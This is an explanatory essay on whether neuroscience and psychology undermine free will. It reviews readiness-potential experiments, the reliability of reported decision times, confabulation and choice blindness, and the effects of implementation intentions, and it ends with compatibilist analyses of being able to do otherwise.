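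If the model is right, the best candidate for the decision to move now is the moment when activity crosses the threshold, which comes shortly before the movement and therefore close to W. The start of the readiness potential would not be a decision. Schurger and colleagues tested the model by playing clicks at unpredictable moments while people waited to move, and asking them to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts up and down, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a click comes, and people should then respond faster. The fastest responses did follow a build-up that looked like a readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for the click.

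Other models explain much of the same data. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) describes one called linear ballistic accumulation, in which activity rises in a straight line at a rate that varies randomly from trial to trial. If activity started at 0 and the threshold were 7, a rate of 2 units a second would lead to a movement after 3.5 seconds, and a rate of 1 unit a second would take 7 seconds. This model also produces a ramp on average and a realistic spread of waiting times. Critics have argued that no evidence yet specifically favours the noisy version.

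In both models the ramp has no special starting event, so both count against the claim that its start is a decision. They differ in when the outcome is settled. Random fluctuations can leave a movement uncertain until just before the ramp reaches the threshold. If the ramp rises in a straight line, its rate fixes the time of the movement seconds in advance, which could give some support to the view that the brain settles things early.

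The fluctuations may partly come from the rest of the body. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, cite evidence that people doing Libet's task are more likely to press the key while breathing out, but not when they respond to something on a screen. To test whether sensations from the hand matter too, the researchers had 78 people do the task after holding a hand in cold water. They expected numbness to make people wait longer before pressing the key, but it made no difference.

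### How far to trust W time

The claim that participants became conscious of deciding 200 milliseconds before moving depends entirely on their reports. Triggiani and colleagues collected many studies in which the reported time of deciding, called W time, shifted for reasons that should not affect when a decision happened.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the reports |
|---|---|
| A beep that seemed to mark the button press came 5 to 60 ms late | W moved later in step with the delay |
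| Participants saw their hand on video with a 120 ms delay | W was 44 ms later |
| A magnetic pulse stimulated the brain 200 ms after the movement started | W was 16 ms earlier |
| The instructions mentioned an "urge" instead of an "intention" | The gap between W and M was 28 ms longer |

The beep, the video and the magnetic pulse all affected people after they had started to move. So people seem to work out when they decided partly from when they think they moved. Most of these shifts are too small to close a gap of 350 milliseconds, but they show that W reports don't directly measure when awareness began, and nobody knows how large the error is. Average W times also differ widely between experiments, from 355 milliseconds before the movement in one to 58 in another.

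The clock itself adds errors. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, trace the clock to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who used a similar device to study how people perceive the timing of sounds and other stimuli. Early researchers found that people reported later times when the pointer moved faster, and that long practice increased such errors. People also tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. Researchers can measure the error for a sound by comparing the reported time with the actual time, but they cannot do this for an intention. People using the clock must also name one instant, although an intention may form gradually.

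If the start of the readiness potential led to awareness of deciding, trials in which it began early should also have early W times. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer found the opposite in 1999. In their study, W time did vary roughly with the timing of a later signal, the lateralised readiness potential, which appears when activity becomes stronger on the side of the brain that controls the moving hand. But when Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, they found no such relationship.

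The readiness potential may instead be part of what people consult when they report an intention. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) argues for this using a new analysis of five earlier experiments. It treats the potential as one of the last stages of brain processing before a movement, which makes it useful to someone asked when they intended to move. In some experiments, the potential may even prompt the report. If so, we should expect it to come before W, since people cannot report a signal until it is there.

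### Interrupting people before they move

Researchers can also find out when people become aware of an intention by interrupting them and asking. Gavenas and colleagues told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they liked. In about half of the trials, a tone sounded before they pressed it, and they had to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to move.

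Sometimes a student pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds of the tone, apparently because it was too late to stop. A readiness potential preceded the tone in those trials. But when the students managed to stop, the readiness potential before the tone was no greater if they said they had been preparing than if they said they had not. An earlier experiment had found a difference, but it may have come from people who were about to move anyway, because Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce it by counting failures to stop as reports of preparing. Reports of preparing were associated with a drop in another signal, the beta rhythm over the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand.

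The researchers conclude that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention, although people may have some access to the activity behind it when asked. Only 20 students had recordings suitable for the main analysis, so it could have missed a small difference.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, found a connection between brain activity and conscious intention in a less artificial task. Participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Between words, a tone sometimes interrupted them, and they said whether they had been about to type a word and, if so, which one. From two experiments with 51 people, the researchers estimated that conscious intentions appeared more than a second before typing would have begun. Activity resembling a readiness potential was stronger before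 the tone when participants said they had been about to type.

An intention that appears more than a second before the movement would come before the average start of Libet's readiness potential. This timing is uncertain because the interruption prevented the movement, so the researchers had to estimate when it would have happened. Someone who has just thought of "giraffe" may also say she was about to type because she has the word in mind, before she has begun to prepare the finger movements. But thinking of a word and meaning to type it is closer to an ordinary intention than a sudden urge to flex the wrist is.

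To explain why their result differs from Libet's, Huang and colleagues use an idea from Matsuhashi and Hallett. As preparation increases, it first reaches a level at which people can notice their intention if asked, and later a higher level at which they notice it without being asked. Libet's participants may have been reporting the moment they noticed it without being asked. If so, the late W time does not mean they lacked conscious access to their intention before then.

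### Choices that matter

Libet's participants had no reason to flex their wrists at one moment rather than another, whereas Mara votes for the roof because she wants a dry building. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports a common criticism that these experiments do not measure free will in the sense we mean when we ask, for example, whether a violent person could have done otherwise.

In 2019 Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues compared choices that mattered with arbitrary ones. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a button for one of them. In some trials their choice could decide which charity received a donation of up to $1,000. In others, the charities would split the money equally whichever button they pressed. A readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only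 an Illusion if You Are, Too* takes this as evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of choice differently, and argues that free will is mainly about decisions that matter. It adds that in a survey of more than 600 people, respondents did not consider arbitrary choices less free.

*A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) describes three other experiments that did not find the difference. In one, participants played a game in which they either tried to free a cartoon whale or had no goal. In another, they gave moral judgements after hearing either that courts would use the judgements in real trials or that nobody would use them. The third compared people about to make a bungee jump of 192 metres with people about to jump down one metre.

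Pech and colleagues then found a difference in the other direction, with a stronger readiness potential before choices that could earn money than before choices that could not. They had expected it to be the same or weaker. In their experiment, 50 people chose between two options by squeezing a grip in one hand or the other. In some trials a good choice earned money, and in the rest neither option earned anything. The strength of the readiness potential did not depend on whether a rewarded choice was easy or hard.

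The participants also squeezed harder when money was at stake, and earlier research had found that people show a larger readiness potential when they make more effort. Their larger readiness potential may therefore reflect effort or motivation more than the kind of decision. These studies do not establish that important decisions lack a readiness potential, but they make it risky to assume that what Libet found for wrist movements holds for all voluntary actions.

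Readiness potentials occur before forced choices as well as free ones, so they don't show that a choice was free. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) showed 49 adults a balloon with either two colours to choose between or a single colour they had to accept. Participants pressed a key as soon as they had settled on a colour. The researchers measured a signal that seems to track how a decision develops, rhythms linked to preparing the hand, and the readiness potential on the left side of the head. None of these differed reliably between free and forced choices. When people responded quickly, the decision signal rose and the hand rhythms weakened more steeply, but each reached about the same level just before the key press, whether the response was fast or slow.

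This suggests that the brain forms a free choice of colour in much the same way as it recognises the only colour available. But the choice was trivial, and both cases involved looking at a balloon, so the result may not extend to decisions such as whether to betray a colleague.

### The veto and the point of no return

Libet put the start of awareness at 150 milliseconds before the movement. He thought the last 50 milliseconds were too late to stop anything, because the motor cortex was already activating the nerves in the spinal cord. That left about 100 milliseconds in which a person could consciously cancel the movement. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which he asked people to prepare to move at a set time but then not move. A readiness potential built up and then faded. Mele objected that people who know from the start that they are not going to move never intend to, so they have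 no intention to veto.

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues ran a better test in 2016. Participants earned points by pressing a button with their foot, unless a light had already turned red. A computer monitored their brain activity and was set to turn the light red whenever it detected a readiness potential. Participants could still cancel the movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have started moving. If it turned red later than that, they usually began to move even though they had seen the signal to stop.

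So a movement is not inevitable once a readiness potential has begun. This bears on whether people's hands would move regardless of what they decided, because until about 200 milliseconds before the movement, participants who decided to stop did stop. But they were responding to a light, and it is harder to study people who change their minds without a signal. The experiment also does not rule out an earlier cause in the brain for a conscious decision to stop. Libet suggested that the veto might not need any unconscious preparation, but he had no direct evidence for that. In a study by Walsh and colleagues in which people sometimes cancelled a key press at the last moment, a brain signal linked to inhibition began about 12 milliseconds before W.

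Shum and colleagues describe a model that doesn't need such an exception. A person becomes aware of an intention when brain activity crosses one threshold, and can no longer stop once it reaches a higher one. If activity crosses the first threshold but falls before reaching the second, the person cancels the movement. On this account, the veto is part of the same process that leads to movement, rather than a separate power.

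People are sometimes wrong about whether they had a chance to stop an action. Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass had participants press buttons quickly in response to shapes on a screen. Occasionally a shape changed colour, and participants then had to decide for themselves whether to press. Afterwards they said whether they had had time to decide. Some of the presses they described as decisions were as fast as presses in trials that required no decision. In those cases, the participants had probably been unable to stop, but later believed they had chosen to press.

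### Had the participants already decided?

Libet's participants had agreed to flex their wrists before any recording began. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, argue that the participants had therefore consciously decided to move before the readiness potential started, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. In the terms used earlier, they already had a distal intention to flex at some point during the trial. Shum and colleagues include this in their model, where participants first use the instructions to set the threshold and how quickly activity builds up, and random fluctuations then determine exactly when they move.

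This seems to describe the experiment well. The researchers asked people not to plan when to move, and anyone who follows that instruction has consciously chosen to leave the timing to whatever comes up. Mara does something similar when she decides during the discussion to vote for the roof. The chair's call determines when she raises her hand, and it would not matter much if she became aware a little late that she was starting to move.

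Even if we place the decision earlier, brain activity can still come before it. In 2014 Mikkel Vinding and colleagues asked 22 people to form an intention to press a key, wait for one turn of the clock, and then press it. Participants said they had formed the intention about 2,558 milliseconds before the key press. Activity towards the front of the head began 382 milliseconds before the reported intention. Brain activity could also precede a decision to take part in an experiment, or Mara's decision about the roof.

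If decisions happen in the brain, we should expect brain activity before a conscious decision, because the thoughts that lead Mara to it are brain activity too. This earlier activity would threaten her freedom if it moved her hand regardless of what she thought or decided, but none of these experiments shows that. So the weakest step in the argument may be the claim that people act freely only if a conscious decision starts the whole process.

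Some writers conclude that a single moment is the wrong place to look for freedom. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* argues that people's freedom develops over time, so asking what caused one movement at one instant misses most of it. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, goes further and proposes replacing free will with a set of abilities that people have to different degrees. These are the abilities to think independently of what is happening around them, act from their own needs, come up with real alternatives, hold themselves to norms, stick to goals over time, and recognise their actions as their own. In Verschure's view, consciousness evaluates what people have done and so shapes what they do next. This takes time and does not require consciousness to trigger movements, so a delay between brain activity and awareness is not a problem for his account.

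A companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), proposes ways to measure each ability. Researchers would disturb one part of the system and check whether the predicted internal change comes before any change in behaviour. For example, if people act from their own needs, their drive should fade when a need is met and come back when the need returns, rather than just follow an outside reward. Each ability has a result that would count against it, and a high score on one ability cannot make up for failing another.

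This would test much more of what people care about than the timing of a wrist movement. But many of the quantities come from Verschure's model of the brain, so anyone who doubts the model has reason to doubt the measurements. Verschure also holds that people come up with alternatives through a deterministic process. An incompatibilist could accept that someone has all six abilities and still deny that she is free, because the past had fixed which alternative she would choose.

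## Does the conscious mind only explain actions after the fact?

Suppose Mara votes to mend the roof and says afterwards that she did it because she wanted a dry building. Some people think that we always find reasons like hers only after we have acted. On their view, bodily processes that Mara is not aware of start and complete the movement of her hand. She then finds a reason and wrongly believes that it and her will produced the movement. This rationalisation view has a weak, a middle and a strong form.

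- Weak form: people are sometimes wrong about why they acted.
- Middle form: the feeling of willing an action is an inference. People do not perceive their decisions moving their bodies. They work out, quickly and without noticing, that their decisions must have done so.
- Strong form: conscious intentions never cause actions.

Mara could be right about her vote even if the weak and middle forms are true. Inferences are often correct, as when someone sees wet pavements and infers that it has rained. Only the strong form implies that her decision had no effect on her hand. Huxley accepted the strong form, and some people think Libet's timing results support it. But most of the evidence for the rationalisation view comes from mistakes people make about themselves.

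### Nietzsche on commanding and obeying

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche rejects Schopenhauer's view that we know our own will better than anything else, and breaks willing down into parts. In his account, willing includes several sensations, such as the feeling of leaving one state and heading for another, and a tension in the muscles that starts even if the limbs stay still. It also includes a thought that directs the act and, above all, the emotion of giving a command.

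When Mara raises her hand, she both gives the command and obeys it. Nietzsche thinks she overlooks this because she uses the word "I" for both roles. People usually will an action only when they expect their bodies to obey, so the movement nearly always follows, and they conclude that willing was enough to produce it. He compares such people to a ruling class that identifies itself with the successes of the whole state.

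This is a version of the middle form, and it does not imply that commands have no effect. A government that repaired the canals may have contributed to a good harvest even if it takes too much credit for it.

Nietzsche goes further in *Twilight of the Idols*, which he wrote in 1888, and claims that the will no longer moves anything. It only accompanies what happens, and may even be absent. He thinks a person's motive is more likely to hide what led to an action than to reveal it. To show how people come to believe in false causes, he describes a sleeper who hears a distant cannon. The shot sets off a dream, but in the dream a story leads up to the shot and seems to explain it. Nietzsche thinks people do much the same when they are awake. They feel well or ill, look for a reason, and accept the first familiar one, because they find any explanation more comfortable than none.

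The dream is a good example of inventing a cause and placing it before its effect, but it gives no reason to think that Mara does this whenever she votes. The claim that wills do nothing is also hard to reconcile with *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche calls both free will and "non-free will" myths and says that real life contains only strong and weak wills. If wills had no effects, it would be hard to say what made one stronger than another.

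### The interpreter

Some of the evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga (1998), a neuroscientist who studied such patients for decades, explains that the right hemisphere processes what appears on the left side of a person's view and controls the left hand, while the left hemisphere does the same for the right side. In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

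In his best-known test, researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. The patient then chose matching pictures from cards that both hemispheres could see, pointing to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. When asked about the shovel, the patient immediately answered that it was for cleaning out the chicken shed, according to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*. The hemisphere that produced this answer had no information about the snow.

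Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* gives another example, in which researchers send the instruction "Walk" to the right hemisphere only. The patient starts walking and, when asked why, says something like "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false or ungrounded explanation of one's own behaviour. Gazzaniga attributes it to a system in the left hemisphere that he calls the interpreter.

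He believes that everyone has one. He told Big Think that the brain has perhaps thousands of systems that control behaviour, and a "little narrator" that afterwards turns the results into a story. But surgeons had cut the fibres that would normally have carried information about the snow to the patient's speaking hemisphere. The patient's answer shows how readily a person can give a reason without knowing the real one, but not how often people with intact brains do this.

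The patient also said that the chicken claw went with the chicken, which correctly explained the right hand's choice. So the interpreter produced one true explanation and one false one, and the patient apparently noticed no difference between them. That is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it feels right, but the true explanation also counts against the idea that the interpreter only makes things up. The left hand chose a shovel, which is a sensible match for snow, so the process that selected it must have involved recognising the scene.

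### Choosing between identical stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people often explain themselves in the same way. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them.

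In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning related pairs raised how often students gave the answer the researchers had in mind, Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they explain their choices by applying common theories about why people like things. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants.

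However, the stockings gave the shoppers nothing to base a preference on. The effect of position appears only when researchers compare many shoppers, so no single shopper could have discovered it by examining her own mind. She may have worked from left to right and settled on the last pair. She was wrong about why she preferred that pair but right that she meant to point to it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that her hand would have pointed there whatever she had decided. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their current feelings and plans.

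### Is the feeling of willing an inference?

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, went beyond people's reasons to the feeling of doing something. They ask readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. A little later the same thing happens again. You would probably start to feel that you were moving the branch. They argue that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs, and that the feeling of willing depends on three cues:

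- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action.
- Consistency: the thought matches the action.
- Exclusivity: the person sees no other likely cause.

You would not feel that you had caused the movement if the branch moved before you thought of it, if a nearby chicken moved instead, or if you saw a lumberjack shaking the tree.

Wegner and Wheatley tested the cue of priority with 51 students. Each student sat opposite an accomplice posing as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds they stopped and rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The student sometimes heard the name of a toy in the picture, such as "swan", through headphones.

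In most trials the accomplice let the student choose where to stop the cursor, but in four the accomplice had secret instructions to force it to stop on a particular toy. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, five seconds, or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

On average, the students rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended and the free stops as 56 per cent. When they heard the word one or five seconds before a forced stop, their ratings averaged about 60 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. The data are thin because the accomplice often failed to force the stop. Each timing had between 27 and 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings.

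Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, objects that the students did not mistakenly feel they had made the forced stops. Their ratings only moved from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. The low end of the scale meant only that the student had allowed the stop, not that someone else had made it. In interviews, the students said they had often searched for the toys they heard named. A student who was looking for the swan may have been happy to let the cursor stop there. In the free trials, Wegner and Wheatley found no reliable evidence that hearing a toy's name drew the students towards it. So the students probably did not steer the cursor to the swan, but they may still have gone along with the accomplice.

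The students had chosen the free stops themselves, yet they rated them as only slightly more than half intended. Sharing a mouse seems to have left them unsure who was doing what. This supports the idea that people use cues to judge what they have done, at least when that is unclear. The result is weaker evidence about Mara, who raises her hand alone.

In a later study, participants watched themselves in a mirror while another person's arms replaced their own. If they heard a command just before the arms carried it out, they felt more control over the movement, but only by about one point on a seven-point scale. Nahmias notes that the average rating stayed below three. People also make the opposite mistake, attributing their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Valerie Fuller told students to sense another person's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" on that person's behalf.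 The other person could not hear the questions, yet the students answered 87 per cent of them correctly and gave the other person 37 per cent of the credit. In 1853 Michael Faraday tested people who believed that spirits were turning the table under their fingers. He put measuring devices between their hands and the table and found that their hands were pushing it.

The three cues do not fully explain the feeling of acting. Nahmias describes Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had lost the sense of where her body was and how it was moving. She learned to get about by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and she saw no other cause, but she felt disembodied and lacked her normal sense of acting. Practised musicians, by contrast, feel that they are the ones playing, although they have no separate thought before each note. The middle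 form is therefore probably partly true. People use their thoughts as evidence of what they have done, but they also rely on sensations from the moving body.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet nobody was continuing its experiments. They wanted a method that could detect when an individual gave false reasons, rather than only show a pattern across a group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had found one that used a card trick.

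Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. In three of each participant's trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the participant had not chosen. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rose to no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. They called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

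The reasons people gave for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for the ones they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the original face, for instance by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. The group later had shoppers taste jams and smell teas, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

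These results are strong evidence that people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make. They have less bearing on how the original choice came about, because the experimenter interfered only after the participant had looked at two faces, preferred one and pointed to it. If someone swapped the minutes of Mara's meeting and she defended a vote she had never cast, we would learn something about her memory and her wish to be consistent, but not that her decision had failed to move her hand.

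Some of the participants may also have changed their minds. A man who picks up the photograph of the dark-haired woman and says he likes her hair may be truthfully describing what he likes about her now. Later studies found that people's preferences often shifted towards the option they had wrongly received. If that happened here, the participants' explanations gave the wrong reasons for their original choice but accurately described what they had come to prefer, and may have influenced what they chose next.

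Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether participants noticed, using two computer experiments. They swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials, measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and later asked participants to identify the pairs that had been swapped.

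| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that participants reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

In both experiments, participants' pupils were larger after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they said nothing about it. Many of them later said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap at the time, and eight of them admitted that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Those eight were playing along rather than confabulating, because the reasons they gave were not sincere.

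Grassi and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that participants often notice swaps without reporting them. Their case is good for the colour photographs but much weaker for the faces, which are closer to the original experiment. With the faces, people identified fewer than a third of the unreported swaps and sometimes picked out trials with no swap. A widened pupil could also reflect mental effort rather than conscious surprise, as researchers had suggested in an earlier study. People who suspect a computer error may also behave differently from people who have just seen a card trick. Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the 13 per cent figure implies.

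### When people know how they chose

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices that people had reasons for. The five studies had 1,144 participants, some of whom made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option was described by nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Afterwards they said how much each feature had mattered to them and whether they had simplified the task, for example by looking at only one feature.

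The researchers then used a statistical model to infer from each person's choices how much weight they had given each feature. A correlation of 1 between the reported and actual weights would mean they matched perfectly in relative size, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| What people chose between | Average correlation between reported and actual weights | People who described their whole method correctly |
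|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 47% |

A guess would have described the method correctly about 17 per cent of the time. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44.

People could have answered accurately by remembering what they had picked and inferring why, as Nisbett and Wilson described. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid these observers for accurate answers. The observers did fairly well but worse than the people who had made the choices, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their own choosing that others cannot learn by watching.

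The task made this easier than it often is in life, because it listed the features in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. About half of those who chose homes used a single feature, which is easy to remember, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. Accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance.

These results are compatible with what Nisbett and Wilson found. People seem to report accurately on considerations they have knowingly weighed, but poorly on influences they would never count as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Mara can probably say how much the cost of the roof mattered to her, but she is less likely to know whether the treasurer's speaking last affected her decision.

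### From "sometimes" to "never"

The strong form of the claim needs much more support than a list of mistakes. Wegner and Wheatley argue that when a thought comes before an action, unconscious processes may have caused both. That is possible, and the feeling of willing cannot rule it out. But they go on to say that "the real causes of human action are unconscious", which does not follow. They also allow in the same article that the feeling can indicate that the mind is causing an action, especially in people who interpret themselves well.

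Like Huxley's frogs and sergeant, Wegner's cases do not show that conscious intentions never cause movements. Nahmias points out that something unusual explains the mistake in each of Wegner's cases, such as an accomplice moving the mouse, but nobody else is moving Mara's arm when she votes.

If the strong form is true, the brain activity involved in conscious intentions branches off from the activity that leads to movement and has no effect on it. Nahmias thinks researchers could discover such a separation but are very unlikely to. He points to monkeys that learned to control a robot arm through recordings of their brain activity, without moving their own arms. People have since done the same. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman paralysed for almost 15 years picked up a bottle of coffee with a robot arm and drank from it. She controlled the arm by intending to move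 her own, so the brain activity involved in her intending could evidently guide a movement.

Even if proximal intentions came too late to have any effect, distal ones might still matter. Someone who plans a lecture in the morning and gives it in the afternoon may say most of its sentences without first intending each one, but her conscious planning could have shaped them all.

### Do plans make people act?

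A direct way to test whether intentions matter is to get a randomly chosen group of people to form them and see whether they act differently from the rest. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied "implementation intentions", his term for plans to do a certain thing when a certain situation arises. An example is "When I finish work on Tuesday, I will go to the pool", as opposed to a goal like "I will exercise more".

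In 2002 Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran asked students to exercise for at least 20 minutes in the following week. In the comparison group, 38 per cent did. Another group read about how exercise prevents heart disease, which strengthened their intention to exercise, but only 35 per cent exercised. A third group read the same material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, and 91 per cent of them did.

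Most effects are smaller. Researchers often measure them by *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of results within a group. Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found a *d* of 0.65, so the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of people who had not made such a plan. In 2013 Ariane Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues found a *d* of only 0.31 for physical activity, and 0.24 at later follow-ups. In 2024 Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests and found values from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome measured.

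Outside the laboratory, the benefit can be modest. Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent a company's employees letters reminding them about free flu vaccinations. Some letters had a space for writing down the date and time of a visit. Adding this space raised the share who got vaccinated by 4.2 percentage points, from 33.1 per cent. A space for the date alone made no reliable difference.

The experimenters chose at random whom to ask to plan, so the planners cannot simply have been more likely to act anyway. This is good evidence against the idea that people's bodies would do the same things whatever they planned. Alfred Mele has used it to argue that conscious intentions are among the causes of what people do.

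It is less clear that people follow through because they are conscious of the plan. The experimenters controlled who received an instruction, but not who was conscious of a plan. Reading "write down when and where" may have set up an unconscious link between a situation and an action, and the conscious plan may have been a side effect. Gollwitzer's own theory is that once people have made a plan, the situation triggers the action automatically. Ute Bayer and colleagues found that such plans could speed up people's responses even when the cue had appeared too briefly for them to notice it. So people may not need a conscious intention at the moment they act.

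Still, people had to understand the instruction, think about their week and choose a time. Nobody has shown that they could do all this without being aware of it. If researchers could give people equally detailed plans unconsciously, and those plans worked just as well, that would be a serious reason to think awareness adds nothing. No experiment of this kind could refute a follower of Huxley, though, because changing what people consciously plan also changes what happens in their brains.

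### Acting for reasons one misreports

If the middle form is true, the feeling of having willed an action is only fallible evidence that one willed it. This weakens any argument for free will that rests on how choosing feels. People may still control what they do, because control depends on how an action came about, not on how well they can describe it afterwards.

Suppose Mara votes for the roof because last winter's damp made her ill, but sincerely says that the treasurer's figures persuaded her. The figures made no difference, and she would have voted against the motion if the damp had been harmless. Her explanation is false, but she still voted for a good reason. In contrast, the Mara who dreads being in a minority, and raises her hand whenever most of her colleagues do, might afterwards give an excellent speech about damp. Philosophers who tie freedom to responding to reasons can say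 that the first Mara acted freely although she misreports why, and that the second is less free despite her good explanation.

Mistaken explanations still cause problems. Suppose Mara tends to vote against proposals from younger colleagues, and each time she sincerely blames the price. Her explanations keep her from noticing the pattern, so she has no reason to correct it. If a colleague shows her the record of her votes, she can decide to read the next proposal without looking at the name on it. That plan will help only if her conscious decisions can affect how she votes.

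## Being able to do otherwise

Suppose Mara's conscious decisions do affect how she votes. She decided to support the motion to mend the roof, that decision made her raise her hand, and a different decision would have kept it down. She can still ask whether she could have decided differently. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allowed only one vote. Whether she could still have voted differently depends on what "could" means.

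### Skill, opportunity and the fixed past

A pianist on a train can play the piano in the sense that she has learned how, but in another sense she can't, because there is no piano. She has what philosophers call a general ability but lacks the opportunity to use it. Suppose instead that she was at home beside her piano and decided to read. She had the skill and the opportunity to play, but we can still ask whether she could have played with everything up to that moment exactly as it was, including her thoughts, her wishes and the state of every neuron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will calls this the "all-in" sense of ability.

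People in a deterministic world would still have skills and opportunities. They would learn the piano, and sometimes there would be one nearby to play. Mara knew how to keep her hand in her lap, and nobody was holding it up. Determinism threatens only the ability to do otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Many compatibilists think free will requires only a weaker ability.

Free will requires more than the possibility of something else happening. The lights might have failed just before the vote, but that was not something Mara was able to do.

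### If she had chosen to

Hobbes, Hume and, in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer all defended some version of the simple conditional analysis:

*A person could have done otherwise if and only if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to.*

Mara passes this test, because her hand would have stayed down if she had chosen to keep it there. She could not have floated up to mend the roof herself, because she would have stayed on the ground even if she had chosen to float. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) points out that the analysis separates what was within a person's control from what was not. The analysis also fits easily with determinism, because even if the past fixed Mara's choice, it can still be true that she would have voted differently if she had chosen to.

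However, the analysis covers only actions, and Mara wants to know whether she could have *chosen* differently. A compatibilist might add that she could have, provided that she would have chosen differently if she had wanted to. But people often want incompatible things. Someone who wants to choose a book and also wants to choose a film may choose the book, though she could surely have chosen the film. She wanted to choose the film but didn't, so wanting to was not enough. Changing "wanted to" to "most strongly wanted to" helps only if people always choose what they most strongly want, which is doubtful.

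Some people also pass the test although they clearly lack the ability. The encyclopedia's entry on free will describes Luke, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. If he did choose to, his phobia would no longer be so severe, and he would go, since his legs work and the door is unlocked. The simple conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies that Luke can go outside.

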